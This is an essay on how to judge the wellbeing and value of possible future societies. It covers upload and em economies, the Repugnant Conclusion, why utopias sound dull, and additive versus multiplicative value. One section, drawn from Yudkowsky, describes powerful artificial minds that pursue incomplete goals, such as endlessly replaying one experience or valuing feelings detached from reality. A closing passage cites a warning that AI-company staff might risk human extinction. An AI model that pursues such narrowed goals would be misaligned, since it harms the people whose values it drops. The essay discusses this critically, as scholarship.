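A model like this can project only what past surveys measured. None of the six variables is about play, affection, respect or purpose. Gallup's question about shared meals came too late for a study published in 2019. The question on social support comes closest to friendship, but it is about help in a crisis. Someone whose brother would lend him money could truthfully answer yes, even if he hadn't laughed with anyone for a month.

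Asking more questions would solve only part of the problem, because a statistical model estimates how much something matters from differences in the data. If people joke with their friends about equally often in every country, joking can't explain why one country's ratings are higher than another's. The model would give it no weight, even if life would be much worse without it. The projection therefore assumes that people in 2050 will still joke with their friends.

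That assumption is safe for the next few decades. It is less safe for a future in which people have changed, and Barrington-Leigh and Galbraith say that a radical transformation could take life ratings outside their range. Philosophers and economists have described such transformations without survey data.

### All work and no fun

*The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, lists activities that people enjoy for their own sake and that arguably give life much of its meaning: humour, love, games, art, sex, dancing, conversation, philosophy, literature, scientific discovery, food and drink, friendship, parenting and sport. In a scenario he calls "All-Work-And-No-Fun", competition makes these activities rare or eliminates them. The remaining workers do repetitive tasks without a break to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Anyone who judged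 this society by its output would think it was flourishing.

Bostrom starts from the idea that people like dancing and jokes because these tastes helped their ancestors survive and have children. Nothing guarantees that the same tastes will stay useful.

Tastes can outlast their usefulness for a while because evolution is slow. People in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support, which is one reason incomes have risen. For two centuries economies have grown faster than populations. Bostrom thinks this situation is temporary and that new technology could end it abruptly.

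The technology he has in mind is the *upload*, a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. A copy of an upload would need no childhood or training, so the number of uploads could double within days. Bostrom calculates that even if people spread into space in every direction at the speed of light, their resources would grow only with the square of time, while unrestricted copying would increase the number of uploads exponentially. Unless someone limited the copying, the result would be a subsistence future, in which average income has fallen so far that most uploads can barely pay for the computers they run on.

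When everyone is close to subsistence, time spent playing has to bring in as much income as work would. Suppose one upload in a thousand never plays, and these uploads double in number every month. The rest spend a tenth of their time playing, so they earn a tenth less and double only 0.9 times a month. The ratio of non-players to players then doubles every ten months. After about 17 years, only one upload in a thousand still plays.

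The result assumes that play does nothing for work. If playing for a tenth of the time made the remaining hours 20% more productive, the players would manage 1.08 doublings a month and would win. On this argument, then, play could survive, but only as much of it as made up for the working time it took. Bostrom describes the bad outcome, without predicting it, to challenge the comfortable belief that evolution, having produced us, will go on producing things we value.

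In the example, the players keep multiplying but become a smaller and smaller share of the population. Bostrom would still call this a disaster, even if nobody ever robbed the players, because the workers would use up matter and energy that could have supported better lives.

He also describes a world in which uploads hire specialised programs to do more and more of their thinking, first arithmetic, then language, and finally decisions about their personal lives. Those who prefer to think for themselves lose out to more efficient rivals. Eventually there may be no conscious minds left to benefit, even though the society could be richer and more inventive than ours.

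### Why showing off may not save dancing

Dancing and parties seem to have had no practical use for our ancestors, who enjoyed them anyway. One explanation is that they were signals of a person's qualities. A peacock's tail shows that he is healthy enough to carry it, and a good joke is hard to make without a quick mind. Future workers might also need to show what they are like, so wit and music might survive.

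Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt this. First, animals put on many of their displays to attract mates, but uploads would reproduce by copying themselves. Second, uploads might have more efficient ways to prove their qualities. Lenders already prefer bank statements to expensive watches, and an auditing firm might one day inspect a mind directly. Third, the displays that survived might be more like a toad's croak than a nightingale's song, and so not worth having. Kwakiutl chiefs on the north-west coast of America, for example, competed for rank by publicly destroying huge amounts of their wealth.

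The point about auditing is the strongest of the three, although it works better for some qualities than for others. An auditor might certify that an upload is intelligent and honest. It would be much harder to certify that a particular group of colleagues would enjoy its company, which is closer to what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge, though an employer might not care whether they did. Signalling also explains only some of the activities on Bostrom's list. Parents who pull faces at a baby aren't trying to impress it, so whether that kind of play survives depends on whether there are still babies.

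Bostrom thinks that only a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could reliably prevent these outcomes. Any smaller power that protected leisure would fall behind its rivals. A singleton could tax ways of living that lacked the valuable activities and subsidise those that had them. But its tax inspectors would need a specification. If the law gave a tax break for dancing, uploads under competitive pressure would do the minimum amount of whatever the law defined as dancing. (Bostrom's later book *Deep Utopia* is about nearly the opposite problem, a world in which nobody needs to work.)

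### Hanson's copied workers

The economist Robin Hanson expects similar competition but is much more cheerful about the result. In *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994), he imagines an uploaded contract lawyer. Whenever someone offers to pay for a copy of her, she agrees if she thinks the copy would earn enough to find its life worth living. Wages for contract lawyers therefore fall to roughly the lowest that any one such lawyer will accept, and her copies may end up doing much of the profession's work.

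The same process would select for certain values. Most uploads would soon be copies of the few capable people who accept very low wages and "value life even when life is hard". Hanson expects them to give up "frills" that don't contribute enough to long-term productivity. Raising children would usually be one of these frills, because copying a trained adult is much cheaper.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) develops the scenario at book length and calls the copies *ems*, short for emulations. Nearly all wages are no more than about four times the cost of running an em's hardware. Ems work perhaps 12 hours of each day as they experience it, and most are temporary copies, made for a short task and then deleted or retired. But ems needn't suffer hunger, illness or pain, and they have friends, lovers and beautiful virtual surroundings in which to spend their free time. "To most ems, it seems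 good to be an em," according to the book's website.

Hanson is optimistic partly because he thinks ems would still be recognisably human. He argues that brains are too complicated to redesign, so ems would probably keep all the main human capacities. But he thinks they might care less about art, sex and parenting, which are all on Bostrom's list.

Another reason is that nearly everyone lived close to subsistence until a few hundred years ago, and Hanson counts a billion people who still do. One of his blog posts is titled "Poor Folks Do Smile", and they do. The woman with tuberculosis near Kilimanjaro presumably smiled when her baby started to stand, but that doesn't settle whether her life was good overall, and few ems would have a baby. Our World in Data (2017) uses Gallup survey answers about standard of living to argue that people living in poverty don't share the romantic view some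 outsiders have of it. This doesn't directly contradict Hanson, because someone can dislike her standard of living and still be glad to be alive.

Hanson also argues that being poor would hurt less where almost everyone is poor, since it would not mark anyone as a failure. This is plausible, and the ban on diamond rings in Kiryas Joel relied on a similar idea. His argument is weaker when he claims that ems would be happy because productive people tend to be happier. Some people may be productive because they are happy, and happy because of friends and families that leave them less time for work. Employers choosing whom to copy might avoid those people.

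The economist Bryan Caplan similarly expects employers to copy "humble workaholics with minimal personal life" (Econlib, 2016). If he is right, we can't assume that ems would want friends and lovers just because most humans do, and Hanson's world would look more like Bostrom's.

Caplan also asks why employers wouldn't use pain to make ems work harder. Hanson answers that employers hardly ever use pain in advanced industrial jobs today, so it probably doesn't work well. Caplan replies that workers today would quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't, and fear of execution motivated them powerfully. An em's quality of life therefore depends heavily on whether it can safely refuse to work, which we can't tell from its wage or hours. Hanson thinks that low wages would leave little profit in owning ems as slaves. That weakens one motive for enslaving them, but an owner who already had some could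 still threaten them.

### What the ems would say

If surveyed, nearly all the ems would probably say their lives were worth living. But Hanson's process makes that answer almost inevitable, because anyone who would have said no would have refused to be copied.

Their contentment wouldn't be an adaptive preference in the usual sense, because they would be copies of people who already wanted little besides work. A hedonist could reasonably say that if they enjoy their lives, it doesn't matter how the world came to be full of them, since evolution selected our own tastes too. An objective list theorist would reply that a population selected not to miss friendship and play still lacks them.

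Temporary copies would make life ratings even harder to interpret. Hanson expects most ems to remember plenty of recent leisure. Suppose an em takes a week's holiday and then makes a thousand copies, each of which works for an hour before someone deletes it. If a researcher interviewed the copies during that hour, they might all rate their lives 8 out of 10, partly because they remember the holiday. Averaging their answers would make it look as if a thousand people had a good balance of work and rest, when there had been one holiday and a thousand hours of work. Hanson says that ems would see the end of a copy as losing a memory rather than as dying. On that view, we should rate the life of the whole family of copies, which we can't do by interviewing them separately.

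Caplan asked Hanson to rate several futures from 0 to 10, and Hanson answered in the comments on another Econlib post (2016). Hanson gave 5 to reaching the age of em and 2 to humans carrying on without AI until they die out naturally. These scores don't show how good he thinks an em's life would be, because he was rating the whole future, including the chance of going further after the ems. He also insisted that his values had no bearing on whether his forecasts were right.

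### Kiryas Joel as evidence

A 2011 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *Is Kiryas Joel an Unhappy Place?*, tried to connect Hanson's scenario to a real community. It quoted The New York Times on the village's large families, low incomes and orderly life, summarised Hanson's prediction, and asked whether the residents were unhappy. The post implied that they were not, and that if people can be happy in a poor and rapidly growing village, they can also be happy in a poor and rapidly growing future.

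One reader objected that the village was nowhere near subsistence. He compared looking for the American community closest to subsistence to searching a billionaires' country club for the member whose circumstances were closest to a beggar's, which wouldn't teach you anything about beggars even if you found one.

The post's author conceded that a growing village had not reached the point where poverty stops growth, but maintained that it was probably the American community closest to Hanson's future. He also pointed out that a subsistence wage isn't fixed. The economist David Ricardo had argued in the early nineteenth century that it depends on custom, meaning what people think they need before they will raise a family. The reader accepted this in principle, but replied that in practice every past society whose population had grown to its limit was terribly poor by modern standards, and that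 uploads would have an incentive to multiply until they had used up everything. Another reader added that high standards wouldn't last, because the families with the lowest standards would have the most children.

The critics had the stronger argument. Public assistance and charity keep most families in the village far above the level at which people stop having children because they can't feed them. Ricardo is right that a "subsistence wage" can mean very different amounts in different places, but this weakens the inference, because contentment at one such wage is little evidence of contentment at a much lower one.

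A different objection applies even if the incomes were comparable. One reader argued that fierce competition would turn uploads into something inhuman and probably worthless, rather than leave them as ordinary humans with less money. The people of Kiryas Joel are ordinary humans, and they have large families, which help make them poor on paper and which the em world would mostly lack.

The village is still evidence that little money and fast population growth are not enough to make people miserable. We would learn more about ems by studying adults who live where they work, without children, among colleagues picked for their devotion to the job. The crew of a ship on a long voyage might be a closer comparison, although sailors can look forward to going home.

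### Muzak and potatoes

The LessWrong post also linked Hanson's future to the *Repugnant Conclusion*, which comes from Parfit's work on population ethics. Suppose we judge outcomes by adding up everyone's wellbeing. Ten billion people with excellent lives, worth 100 each, total 1 trillion. Two trillion people with lives barely worth living, worth 1 each, total 2 trillion, so the second population counts as better. Parfit found this very hard to accept.

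In the essay *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (1986), Parfit describes what a life in the larger population might be like. These people never suffer, but all they have is "muzak and potatoes". (Muzak is the bland recorded music that shops and hotels play in the background.)

Parfit can stipulate that such a life is barely worth living, so a reader who imagines a family laughing together over their potatoes has imagined a better life than the one he meant. But someone who judges a future society has to reason in the opposite direction. She has to work out how good the lives are from facts such as the diet, the wage and the hours of work, and those facts alone don't determine the answer.

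In the late eighteenth century, poor families in much of Ireland ate little but potatoes for most of the year. Ricardo later wrote that an English labourer would consider potatoes and a mud cabin too little to raise a family on. But the English writer Arthur Young, who travelled around Ireland in the 1770s, reported in *A Tour in Ireland* that dancing was almost universal in the cabins of the poor. Dancing masters went from cabin to cabin with a piper or a blind fiddler and charged sixpence a quarter.

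Judging by Young's report, it would be a mistake to call these families deprived, though someone who knew only their diet might have placed them close to Parfit's imaginary people. But his report is also incomplete, because depending on one crop was extremely dangerous. When blight destroyed the potatoes from 1845 onwards, about a million people died.

When a life seems close to the line between worth living and not, a small gap in its description can reverse the verdict. Suppose the music and the potatoes together are worth 1. If the people also have close friends, worth 20, each life is worth 21. If they have nobody, and loneliness counts for −5, each life is worth −4. A description that mentions only the music and the potatoes fits both cases, but for two trillion people the total is either 42 trillion or −8 trillion. A judge who looks at many varied lives will overrate some and underrate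 others, so her mistakes may partly cancel out, but they won't if every life has the same thing missing. This is a particular danger with ems, because Hanson expects most of them to be copies of about a thousand people.

Hanson describes future life much more fully than Parfit does, including friends, lovers and beautiful places to spend an evening. He and Bostrom start from nearly the same economics, so wages and hours don't explain why Hanson describes evenings spent with others while Bostrom describes more work. They differ mainly over how far competition could change human minds, and over whether socializing and play make people better workers. Researchers could study the second question now by testing whether teams that eat and joke together get more done. Even if they do, only the socializing that improves work would survive competition, so an em might still have lunch with colleagues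 but lose touch with a friend in another trade.

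## Why do good future societies sound bad when described?

Parfit meant his imagined life of muzak and potatoes to sound bleak. Writers who want to describe a wonderful future often make it sound bleak by accident, because readers have to guess at whatever is left out. Suppose someone tells a stranger that a family in Ohio is healthy, safe and well fed, and that the parents work short hours. A stranger who has lived in Ohio will assume that the family also jokes, quarrels and has friends, but one who knows only the description may picture four healthy people sitting in silence. If she concludes that they live badly, she is wrong, even though everything she heard was true and favourable.

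### Dull, homogeneous and alien

In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Holden Karnofsky describes his reaction to a summary of *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's 1948 novel about an ideal community. Its members work about four hours a day, choose where to work, and spend the rest of their time on music, chess, tennis and other interests. Karnofsky thought each sentence of the summary described an improvement on most people's lives today. Yet he pictured fake smiles, half-hearted tennis players wondering what it was all for, and a vague pressure not to complain, though the summary mentioned none of these.

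He thinks that descriptions of utopia tend to sound dull, homogeneous and alien. They sound dull because they leave out conflict and difficulty. People often grow close by getting through hard times together, so a reader who sees no conflict may conclude that friendship is missing too. Humour is often at somebody's expense, so in a community without friction, nobody could tease a father about his singing.

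Utopias sound homogeneous because a writer who describes daily life has to pick particular activities, and any one way of life appeals to few people. If the writer picks tennis, a reader who hates tennis imagines having to play it. Utopias also sound alien because we value many things about our lives that we can't easily name. The writer forgets to include them, and the reader feels that something is missing without knowing what.

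Writers can partly avoid this problem by describing their utopias in less detail. Robert Nozick, for example, proposed a utopia in which people who dislike their community can leave and start another. Readers can imagine keeping whatever they like about their present lives. But Karnofsky points out that such a world is hard to picture, and so not very compelling.

### Asking people to rate utopias

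Karnofsky collected utopias from existing writings, added some of his own, and asked several hundred people to rate the most appealing ones on a five-point scale. He recruited them through Positly, an online service for finding study participants, instead of asking readers of his blog. None of the utopias averaged as high as 4. The highest-rated was a world where people may do anything that doesn't interfere with someone else's life, and technology has made everyone rich enough to afford what they want. This surprised him because the respondents were overwhelmingly on the political left. A utopia he had written that centered on government did very badly.

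The winning description ends with everyone having "strong friendships and daily activities that they enjoy", so respondents didn't have to guess whether people there had company. But that can't fully explain its success, because a version that left out the happiness, wealth and fulfilment still came third.

Single features scored much higher than whole societies. Karnofsky, in *Visualizing Utopia*, reports average scores of 4.5 or more for a world where nobody goes hungry, one without violent conflict, and one without discrimination by race or gender. Whole societies could score lower even if nothing is wrong with them. If a description has ten features, each liked by 90% of people, and liking any one is unrelated to liking the others, only about 35% of people will like all ten.

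Average ratings can also hide people's enthusiasm for particular societies. *Profiles of an Ideal Society* (Fernando, Burden and colleagues, 2022) found that most people sampled in Australia, China, Britain and the United States favoured one of four ideal societies: modern green, primitivist, futuristic or religious. Suppose a quarter of respondents favour each, and everyone rates their own ideal 5 out of 5 and the others 3. Each society then averages 3.5, even though every respondent gave one of them the top rating.

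### Relief from hunger and toothache

The three features that scored so well are all absences of something bad. George Orwell, writing as John Freeman (1943), argued in *Can Socialists Be Happy?* that people can't describe happiness, and perhaps can't even imagine it, except by contrast with something worse. The Cratchits in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol* are convincingly happy because for once they have enough to eat. H. G. Wells's utopias have abolished war, poverty, disease and overwork, as nearly everyone would wish, but Orwell doubted that anybody wanted to live in them. Christian writers described hell in convincing detail, but for heaven they fell back on gold, jewels and words like "bliss".

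Orwell compared the inventors of utopias to a man with a toothache who thinks happiness consists in not having a toothache. They took something that was valuable only because it was temporary and made it permanent.

Orwell's diagnosis could point to a fault in the descriptions or in the societies. Relief may just be the easiest kind of happiness to describe, in which case people in a good society may be happy in ways that no writer has managed to convey. But if it is the only kind, they will be bored. Orwell's examples are mostly about food, rest and comfort, and he is probably right that those pleasures fade, but he is less convincing about company. Stevenson's boys weren't escaping from anything when they hid lanterns under their coats, and old friends can enjoy a dinner without having been lonely first.

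Orwell thought the real aim of socialism was human brotherhood, with happiness as a possible by-product. He advised socialists to settle the broad direction and not try to predict the details. Following this advice avoids bad utopian writing, but it doesn't help someone who has to compare two possible futures.

### Benjamin Franklin in the twenty-first century

A future might also disturb us because it is better than the present. In *Eutopia is Scary*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) imagines bringing Benjamin Franklin from the eighteenth century to the early twenty-first. Franklin would probably agree that life had improved, but Yudkowsky expects he would also be amazed, disgusted and frightened. The past can shock us too, as when we learn that people in the sixteenth century set cats on fire for entertainment. Yudkowsky thinks writers fail to describe a good future partly because they try to make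 it comforting and safe.

He tried the opposite in a piece of fiction. Whenever he thought of an arguably good idea that offended him, he added it to his imaginary world, but he never deliberately made the world worse. He got rid of textbooks, for example, and made talking about science in public as rude as giving away the end of a film. This went against his belief that science should be public knowledge. Yet the world attracted him so strongly that he began to wonder whether textbooks did take the fun out of science.

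His change of heart shows that a repellent idea can become attractive once someone imagines living with it, but not that the idea is good. Without textbooks, there might be fewer competent doctors. Yudkowsky also warns against assuming that an idea is right because it is shocking, since most possible changes make things worse.

Our shock at a future society might tell us little about whether it is better than the present. Suppose that 10 of 100 possible futures are better than the present and 90 are worse, and that 9 of the better ones and 72 of the worse ones would shock us. Then 9 of the 81 shocking futures are better, so learning that a future is shocking raises the chance that it is better from 10% to only 11%.

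### Kindness, wealth and technology

Some people may worry less about how strange a future is than about how its inhabitants would treat each other. In the eight studies in *Collective futures* (Bain, Hornsey and colleagues, 2013), 595 people each imagined the year 2050 after one change. In three studies, the change was progress against climate change, looser abortion laws or legal marijuana. In the other five, a religious group had gained power. Participants rated how this society would differ from today's. The researchers then looked at which expectations went with support for the change now, such as willingness to vote for a Muslim politician.

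Robin Hanson's blog post *What About The Future Matters?* quotes the detailed results.

| What people expected to change by 2050 | Link with support for the change today |
|---|---|
| Warmth and morality of people's character | Consistent, and independent of the other ratings |
| Crime, poverty, disease and similar problems | Some link overall, which disappeared after allowing for warmth and morality |
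| Science, technology, education, community groups | Significant in one study |
| Values such as tradition, self-discipline, honesty and equality | Significant in half the studies, but no overall link after allowing for other values |
| Values such as ambition, wealth, freedom and creativity | Little evidence of any |

The average study had only about 74 participants. With a sample that small, a correlation has to reach about 0.23 (where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one) to be statistically significant, so a single study could easily miss a weak link with technology. Because the researchers also grouped technology with volunteering and community groups, the results don't neatly separate material progress from social life.

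The direction of causation is also uncertain. Someone's opposition to legal marijuana may lead her to predict that it would make people less honest, rather than the reverse. Supporting a policy also isn't the same as wanting to live in the society it might produce.

Hanson concludes that people hardly care about poverty, disease or technology in the distant future. He suggests that people think about the far future abstractly, and that abstract opinions serve largely to make a good impression. People who hope that future people will be kind show their friends that they approve of kindness. Hanson finds this sad, because the people of 2050 will care about many other things.

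He also says in his post that people cared slightly more about success, pleasure and wealth than about the other neglected items, but the results he quotes don't support this. He lists wealth and pleasure among the things people cared little about in the *Choices* chapter of *The Age of Em*.

The studies didn't test Hanson's explanation. If he is right, people should emphasise kindness less when nobody can learn their answers. A simpler explanation is that people value kindness and expect it to affect almost everything else, since living among dishonest neighbours would be unpleasant even in a rich society. Either way, a writer who describes only incomes and machines leaves readers to guess how kind people would be, which is the expectation most closely tied to their support for a future society.

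### When the unease is justified

Readers may also be right that the society described has lost something important. The AI researcher Richard Ngo worries that material progress can weaken social life. People who spend less time obtaining necessities can be more individualistic, and they have more time for status competitions in which the losses outweigh the gains. Ngo points out that people who imagine a transformed humanity tend to list the traits of individuals, such as happiness, long life and intelligence, although most people say relationships make their lives meaningful.

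There is some evidence for the worry that people see less of each other as they become better off. The Tsimane received fewer visitors as their food improved, and the wives who moved to Debden got better houses but saw their relatives far less. But how often people eat together has little to do with national income, so a rich society doesn't have to be lonely.

Franklin could be partly right to be horrified by us. If he objected to women voting, we would say he was wrong, but if he objected that so many Americans eat alone, we might agree. He could feel equally strongly about both, so we would have to consider what he was objecting to.

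### Telling a bad description from a bad society

A reader can check whether the fault lies in a society or in its description by imagining an ordinary good evening there. If the evening fits everything the author has stipulated, the description may just be thin. But a reader who would miss something the society rules out is objecting to the society itself. The members of Walden Two have plenty of free time, so two friends could spend an evening arguing over a game of chess, but their customs make it taboo to thank each other for the game. In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), the state raises all the children, so no child could fall asleep against her father's shoulder after dinner.

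An evening of dancing may never happen even in a society where it is possible. Bostrom's competitive future allows dancing, but uploads who spend time on it fall behind. The reader should therefore also ask who would have time for such an evening and what they would lose by taking it.

Karnofsky imagines two futures that differ mainly in how calm people are. In the first, nobody has to work for food, and people create elaborate art and games. They still marry, compete, envy each other and make fun of other people's tastes. In the second, meditation and similar practices have made nearly everyone calmer, so failure and jealousy hurt less. Karnofsky thinks the second sounds a little more dull, homogeneous and alien. Missing detail is unlikely to explain this, because he describes the two worlds as otherwise the same. Either the calm removes something valuable, or readers aren't used to people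 who are so calm.

Describing our own society just as briefly can show how much of our unease about a future society comes from the style of description. For example, we could say that most adults spend their days doing what an employer tells them, then sit in front of screens until they go to sleep. If that sounds as bleak as the future society, readers can infer little from their reactions about how good either society is.

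Karnofsky thinks it is reasonable to resist a very different world that people haven't reached gradually, because gradual change lets them try things and abandon those that go wrong. For example, attitudes to casual sex have moved some way towards those in *Brave New World*, but people who want to be monogamous still can be. A future is less worrying if people can still choose the old way of life.

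Gradual change can also hide a loss. If each generation shares 10% fewer meals than its parents did, the number of shared meals will fall by more than half after seven generations. Yet each generation may notice little difference, and the last could sincerely say that nothing was wrong.

Asking readers with different ideals what they would miss also helps. If one objects to the tennis and another to the lack of religion, the writer may only need to show more than one way of life. If green, futurist and religious readers all object that nobody seems to have friends, the writer should try adding friendships to the description. If that would require changing how the society works, the readers have found a fault in the society itself.

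## How much of a future's value depends on the parts left out?

If nobody in a described society seems to have friends, that may be a real fault, but readers still have to decide how serious it is. People there might be healthy, free and busy with work they love. A single missing part could take away a little of such a society's value or nearly all of it, depending on how the parts of a good life combine.

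Suppose wellbeing has ten equally important components, each scored from 0 to 1. One society scores 1 on nine of them and 0.1 on friendship. Another scores 0.8 on all ten.

| | Nine components at 1, friendship at 0.1 | All ten components at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Product | 0.10 | 0.11 |

If we average the scores, a lack of friendship can lower a society's score by at most friendship's weight, a tenth of the total, and the nearly friendless society scores higher. If we multiply them, the lack of friendship removes 90% of the value, and the society that does fairly well on everything scores slightly higher.

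A judge who left friendship off her list would give the nearly friendless society a perfect score whether she averaged or multiplied. Her score would be too high by 0.09 if averaging is correct and by 0.9 if multiplying is.

Some ways of multiplying penalize low scores less. If we first raise each score to the power of its weight, as in the Human Development Index, the nearly friendless society gets 0.79 and the other 0.80. A friendship score of 0.1 then lowers the total by about a fifth, though a score of exactly zero would still make the total zero. Multiplying is a simple way to represent some of what Moore called organic unities. Sen's partial rankings avoid the choice between these rules, because a society that is better on every component ranks higher under all of them.

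### A future without boredom

Yudkowsky (2009), in *Value is Fragile*, argued that the future could lose nearly all its value through a single omission. He was thinking of powerful artificial minds that pursue their goals as far as they can. If such a mind had almost every human value but lacked our dislike of repetition, it might work out which experience was best and replay it until the end of time.

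Another such mind might want the feelings that people enjoy without caring whether they correspond to anything real. It would feel that it had helped a friend when it had helped nobody, as in Nozick's experience machine. A third might value discoveries but not conscious experience, and keep making real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he isn't sure this last case is possible.

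According to Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), losing any one of sympathy, boredom or consciousness would remove most of the future's expected value. He doesn't think every omission would do this, so his view is compatible with a mixed rule, in which a few components multiply and the rest add up.

Even boredom is hard to specify. *In Praise of Boredom* (rerun by MinibearRex, 2013) explains that we want to get bored with playing the same level of a video game but not with breathing, and that changing the shade of the pixels shouldn't make it count as a new game. A rule against repetition would also need an exception for a family that eats dinner together every night.

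Yudkowsky's examples all involve something powerful that pursues an incomplete set of goals. An omission is usually less dangerous when the list is only used to judge a society. The family in Ohio goes on joking even though the American Time Use Survey has no way to record it. Leaving friendship off a list does the most harm when people or machines adopt the list as their goal.

Robin Hanson disagreed with the argument and asked, in the comment thread *What is human morals and metamorals?*, whether Yudkowsky thought the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values. Yudkowsky replied that evolution's path looks lucky to us because we judge it by the values it gave us. His reply explains why we approve of the result, but not how many other results we would also approve of.

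Yudkowsky guessed that a naturally evolved alien species would have a medium chance of feeling boredom as we do and a low chance of having a sense of humour. One reader asked what humour had to do with whether a civilisation was complex and interesting. By that standard, a society in which nobody joked could be a complete success.

The same reader compared human values to the 8,000 parts of the function that the chess computer Deep Blue used to evaluate positions. Someone who lost all of them could build replacements, knowing only that the aim was to win at chess. Another reader answered that if Deep Blue had taken joy in the parts themselves, losing them would have been a disaster even if it kept winning. Similarly, if play is a constituent of living well and not just a cause of it, a society that replaced play with something equally useful would survive but would still have lost something.

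### Five things that have to go right

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, of the research organisation Forethought, reach a similar conclusion in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) without assuming that a machine is in charge. They give extinction a value of 0 and the "best feasible future" a value of 1. The best feasible future is what humanity would achieve at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A *eutopia* has at least 90% of that value, and a "mostly-great" future has at least 50%.

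They define these fractions using gambles. A future is worth 0.5 if having it for certain would be exactly as good as a gamble with a 50% chance of the best feasible future and a 50% chance of extinction.

They then describe a "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They can choose among many groups and cultures, war has ended, and animals suffer very little. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the paper, Moorhouse and MacAskill say they would intuitively much prefer a guarantee of this future to a 10% chance of the best one and a 90% chance of extinction. If that intuition is right, the common-sense utopia is worth more than 0.1, but they conclude that the intuition is mistaken.

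Part of their case is that many separate things have to go right. They illustrate this by treating a future's value as the product of independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of the others is worth 0.034, while one at the 99.9th percentile is worth 0.48. On these assumptions, only about 1.5% of futures are at least half as valuable as the one at the 99.9th percentile. If we average the factors instead of multiplying them, about 69% are.

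The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the decision to multiply. To support multiplying, Moorhouse and MacAskill mention people whose lives go well in every way except for chronic pain or severe depression. Only that one problem separates these people from the best lives available today, but their wellbeing may be much closer to an average person's.

### What multiplying assumes

The five factors vary independently in this example, but in practice good things often occur together. People who have time for friends probably also have time for play. If all five factors always had the same score, about 13% of futures would reach half the value of the excellent one, instead of 1.5%. That is still a minority, so such links weaken the conclusion but don't reverse it.

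The result also depends on how finely we divide the list. A score of 0.8 on relationships takes a fifth off a society's value. If we replace relationships with friendship, family and neighbourliness, and the society scores 0.8 on each, it loses nearly half its value, though nobody's life has changed. Raising each score to the power of its weight would solve this problem, as long as the weights of the three new items added up to the old one's weight.

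Multiplying also requires a true zero. Zero income is easy to define, but zero respect is much harder. Suppose one researcher scores companionship in two villages as 2 and 4, and another, whose scale starts at 10 instead of 0, scores them as 12 and 14. If we add up scores, the gap between the villages is the same on both scales, but if we multiply, companionship makes the second village twice as good on the first scale and only a sixth better on the other.

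The example can't represent a future worse than extinction, because none of its factors can fall below zero. Yet a society in which cruelty had replaced affection might be worse than extinction. Allowing negative scores wouldn't fix this, because the product of two negative factors is positive.

Finally, people can make up for some losses. Some people, as Lindsey noted, thrive with few close ties, but strictly multiplying the components would give a contented hermit's life almost no value. A rule that multiplies some components and adds others seems more realistic. Consciousness may well be a multiplier, since nothing can be good for someone who experiences nothing, while a love of music probably only adds to a life. But if we have forgotten a component, we don't know which kind it is.

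### Moral views that are hard to satisfy

Moorhouse and MacAskill also give an argument that doesn't rely on five factors. Many moral outlooks imply that today's world falls far short of what it could be. Opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year, cosmopolitans to the millions of children who die of preventable diseases, and socialists to inequality and alienated work. Many religious people think that most of humanity follows the wrong faith. Greater wealth wouldn't automatically remove these objections, and a future that satisfied one group might horrify another.

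They then sort views by how value increases as people use more resources. They call a view *easygoing* if many futures come close to the best one, and *fussy* if few do.

| View of value | What a mostly-great future requires |
|---|---|
| Value grows in proportion to resources, without limit | Using most of the 20 billion galaxies within reach for almost exactly the best purpose |
| The value of the whole universe has an upper limit | Much the same, because humanity can affect so little of the universe that the limit makes no practical difference |
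| The value humanity can add has a low limit, and good and bad things count separately | Keeping bad uses of resources below about one part in 10²² |
| The value humanity can add has a low limit, and we subtract bad things from good ones first | Much less, so many different futures would qualify |

Only the last view is easygoing, and Moorhouse and MacAskill find it implausible. Suppose a million galaxies of misery exactly balance a million galaxies of happiness, making the future no better than extinction. On this view, adding one common-sense utopia around a single star could make that future a eutopia. They conclude that eutopia is a narrow target on most plausible views.

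Their classification covers only views that can compare any two futures and put a number on the difference. Someone who shares Sen's doubts about complete rankings might say that a galaxy of identical blissful minds is neither better nor worse than a planet of families having dinner, nor exactly as good. On that view, there may be no answer to what fraction of the best possible value either one reaches.

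### Living well and falling short of the best

Whether the people of a future live well is a different question from how much of the best possible value that future achieves. If value grows in proportion to resources, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only about one 20-billionth of the value humanity could, solely because it left the other galaxies unused. Everyone in it might still have close friends, good jokes and work that mattered to them. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that many futures far below their threshold would be "truly wonderful, in absolute terms".

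A future can also contain a great deal of value while each person's life contains very little. If we add up wellbeing, a large enough population living on only muzak and potatoes, in Parfit's example, counts as better than a smaller one whose members all live splendidly.

Reaching only 5% of a future's potential therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people in it are deprived, and a high percentage doesn't show that anybody lives well. How well people live and how much of its potential a future reaches are closely related when the same component is missing from every life. If nobody has a friend, for example, people live worse and the future as a whole loses value.

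Confusing the questions could be dangerous. If a common-sense utopia is worth less than 0.1, then a 10% chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than getting that utopia for certain. In *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks warns that utilitarians at AI companies might act on such reasoning, risking human extinction to achieve the cosmos full of blissful AIs that they imagine.

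Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that someone can rank futures by value without believing that we should always pursue the most valuable one. They also compare two options:

- a safer one, with a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of eutopia and a 5% chance of extinction;
- a riskier one, with a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a terrible future.

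Which option is better depends on how we weigh rival moral views. One method makes the riskier option far worse than extinction, while another makes it by far the better choice. With so much disagreement over the method, it would be reckless to risk losing a society whose members live well.

### Reaching the target on purpose

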